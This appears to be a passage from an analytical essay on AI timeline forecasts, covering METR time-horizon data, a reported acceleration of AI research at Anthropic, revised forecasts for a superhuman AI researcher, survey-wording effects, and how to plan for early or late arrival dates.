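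On OpenAI's own work, agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of a few hours, several months after METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a much larger gap at 80% success. He puts the real horizon at about 9 minutes within Google and 16 minutes within OpenAI, and estimates that extending METR's measurements gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long.

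If real work improved at the same rate as the tests, a 33-fold gap would only delay the date by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. But four months is a short period, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If people give a better model harder work, its success rate will understate the improvement.

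*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a test of six AI models on Epoch AI's own office work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of AI ability.

### The forecasts of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on the company's own index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

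Five days later the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%. They now forecast that a *Superhuman AI Researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

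The forecast used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's *research taste*, its skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff's reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. The full model, restricted to cases that matched the 1.7 figure, gave February 2027. Two of these results depend directly on figures from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest influence on the forecast, so the results are not fully independent.

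The public can't check most of that report. Anthropic removed the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts the report with OpenAI's, which contained more data and found only a small acceleration. OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index had risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The acceleration in the first report was 90%.

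Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, and cites two economists who think higher spending explains a good part of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause, but spending also buys staff and data. A doubling at one company is therefore plausible but poorly established, which makes it weak evidence for moving a date by a year or more. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

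### Different machines, different dates

Kokotajlo has moved his dates in both directions. They slipped by a year while he was writing *AI 2027*, but between the start of 2026 and April he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good's dates for thinking machines, by contrast, had moved later as the years passed without one.

Forecasters disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. In July 2026, the central date among Metaculus forecasters was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for a general system that must also be able to assemble a model car.

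*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) used a demanding definition, under which an AI had to be better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

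| Forecast | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers preferable to the best human team | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including a physical test | 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

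All these dates are for the machine's invention, and widespread use could come much later.

The wording of a question can change a forecast even when it describes nearly the same machine. In the 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when the question was about every *occupation*. A machine that can do every task in a job should be able to do the job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend.

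Surveys can also ask about timing in two ways. They can fix the probability and ask for the year ("When will there be a 50% chance?"), or fix the year and ask for the probability ("How likely is it by 2047?"). Someone who answers 2047 to the first question should answer 50% to the second. AI Impacts (2017) found that both AI experts and ordinary online workers tended to give later forecasts when asked for a probability. It called the evidence modest and did not know which form was more reliable. A forecast from a survey that used only one form may therefore be early or late because of how the question was asked.

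### Can present methods get there at all?

Each trend above can support a date only if the methods behind it can reach the threshold. Yann LeCun, whose team built the ZIP-code network and who later led AI research at Meta, argues that large language models are not a workable route to human-level intelligence, because a system that learns mainly from text doesn't understand well enough how the physical world behaves. If he is right, longer time horizons measure progress in methods that won't reach the threshold, and the date depends on when somebody finds a method that can.

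That discovery would be like the missing idea in the earlier example, which had the same chance of being found each year, so its date would be very hard to predict. A reader who is unsure whether LeCun is right can still include that possibility in a forecast. Suppose a trend gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, and the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that present methods can't reach it and no other method will be ready by then. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50% = 35%.

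METR's tests of judgement give LeCun's view some support. But language models have gone well past limits that earlier critics predicted, including Bar-Hillel's "box in the pen" problem, so a weakness in 2026 is not necessarily permanent.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Toby Ord concludes that people should plan for both early and late dates rather than choose between them. Experts who know the evidence disagree by decades, and nobody can be sure that their own side has better judgment. Many of the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work was 2030, but he gave a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years away. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world or double the speed of scientific progress was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Both forecasts came before METR's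 report on Anthropic.

Ord warns officials against picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the date becomes clear, because by then it will be too late for most preparations. He thinks that governments do too little to prepare for an early date, but that people already working on AI risk may neglect slower projects. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, but it keeps 80% of its expected value even if there is a one in five chance that AI transforms the world first.

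One reader agreed that the date was uncertain but replied that most people in the field should still work as if it were early. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years. He argued that an early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people would have prepared for it, so each person's work would matter more. He also argued that work aimed at an early date would usually remain useful if advanced AI arrived late, while work aimed at a late date would less often be useful if it arrived early.

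A small example shows where they differ. Suppose a quick project is worth 10 if AI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while a slow project is worth nothing if AI comes early and 5 if it comes late. If *p* is the chance of an early date, the quick project is better when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 5(1 − p)

which is true whenever *p* is above 3/13, or about 23%. At Ord's 20% the slow project is slightly better, and at the reader's 25% the quick one is. Such close cases depend on the exact probability, but a project that is worth 50 if AI comes late is better than the quick one at either figure. Zvi, who expects an early date more than Ord does, makes a similar point about whole plans. He would reject one that needs more time than 2027 allows, and also one that has no fallback if 2027 passes without a superintelligence.
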